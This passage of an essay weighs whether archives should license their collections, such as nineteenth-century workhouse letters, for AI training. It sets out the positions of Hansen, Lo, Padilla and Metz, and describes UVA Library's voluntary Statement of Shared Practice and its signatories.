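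Hansen also worries that seeking compensation gives an archive a reason to keep letters offline, since it can charge more for those nobody else has seen. Large companies have lawyers who can negotiate access, while a graduate student or a small non-profit may give up. Hansen prefers the approach of the Wikimedia Foundation, which sells companies a convenient data feed while Wikipedia stays free for everyone. Archives could do the same, but they would earn less if their collections were small or the companies had already taken what they wanted.

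Withholding material could also make general-purpose models worse at history. Harvard's dataset consists largely of nineteenth- and early twentieth-century print, where officials published their accounts of institutions like the workhouse. If archives release the printed reports and withhold the inmates' letters, a model will learn about workhouses mainly from the people who ran them. One archive's 600 pages of letters would make almost no difference to a large model, but thousands of archives with similar policies might. Retrieval helps only people whose AI tool is connected to the archive.

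Lo replies that the protocol limits what an institution does with its collections, not who may read them. People can still read, cite and teach with the letters. Lo considers permitting training closer to disposing of a collection than to lending it, because the decision is irreversible, so the archive needs a positive reason to permit it. Lo accepts that current models cannot meet the standard and considers this appropriate for an irreversible act, but would revise the standard if tracing improved. Lo's essay also changes the January slogan from "no access without control" to "no access without accountability", although the conditions are much the same.

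Irreversibility is a good reason for caution when someone is likely to object later, as with oral histories or the papers of living people, but a weaker reason to withhold an 1847 workhouse letter that harms nobody and that historians would like more people to know about. Padilla finds Hansen's case more convincing than the protocol but would keep exceptions for Indigenous data and oral histories. Padilla's position seems the better default. For the inmates' letters, the archivist could publish transcriptions with their catalogue entries and accept that developers will train on them.

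Metz also warns that donors may stop giving to archives if they think AI companies will absorb whatever they give, leaving archives with no new material to open or withhold. This is plausible, but Metz cites only one donor's contract as evidence and gives no figures on lost gifts.

### Bargaining together

An archive that negotiates alone doesn't know what terms other archives have accepted, but the company it is negotiating with does. Lo proposes a shared professional standard, which a librarian could also show to university lawyers who want to sign quickly.

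UVA Library's *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026) turns the protocol's main ideas into six commitments. Signatories agree to classify requests in the same way, consider scanning and training rights separately, prefer retrieval, and presume against approving broad commercial training. They also contribute to a confidential ledger of the kinds of requests they receive and the general terms offered.

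The statement is voluntary, and signatories can still approve any request. The ledger excludes prices, presumably to avoid problems with competition law. The county archive could therefore learn from it that other archives had been offered free scanning in exchange for training rights, but not whether £60,000 was a poor price.

Institutions sign the statement, not the protocol, according to UVA Library's *Frequently asked questions about the AI Statement of Shared Practice*. The first signatories were twelve American university libraries, including Duke, Northwestern and Wisconsin–Madison. By June 2026 there were 19 signatories, according to Colgate University's *AI Archival Protocol*. The protocol has fewer known adopters. UVA's special collections library follows it, according to UVA Library's *Archives and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Rare Book School (2026), also in Virginia,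 has endorsed it.

Nineteen libraries are too few to stop a developer from going elsewhere, but they may be enough to make some terms seem normal. None of them appears to have published a decision on a company's training request, so it is unclear whether the statement has changed any deal. The signatories plan to review the statement by February 2027, and it expires on 3 April unless they renew it.
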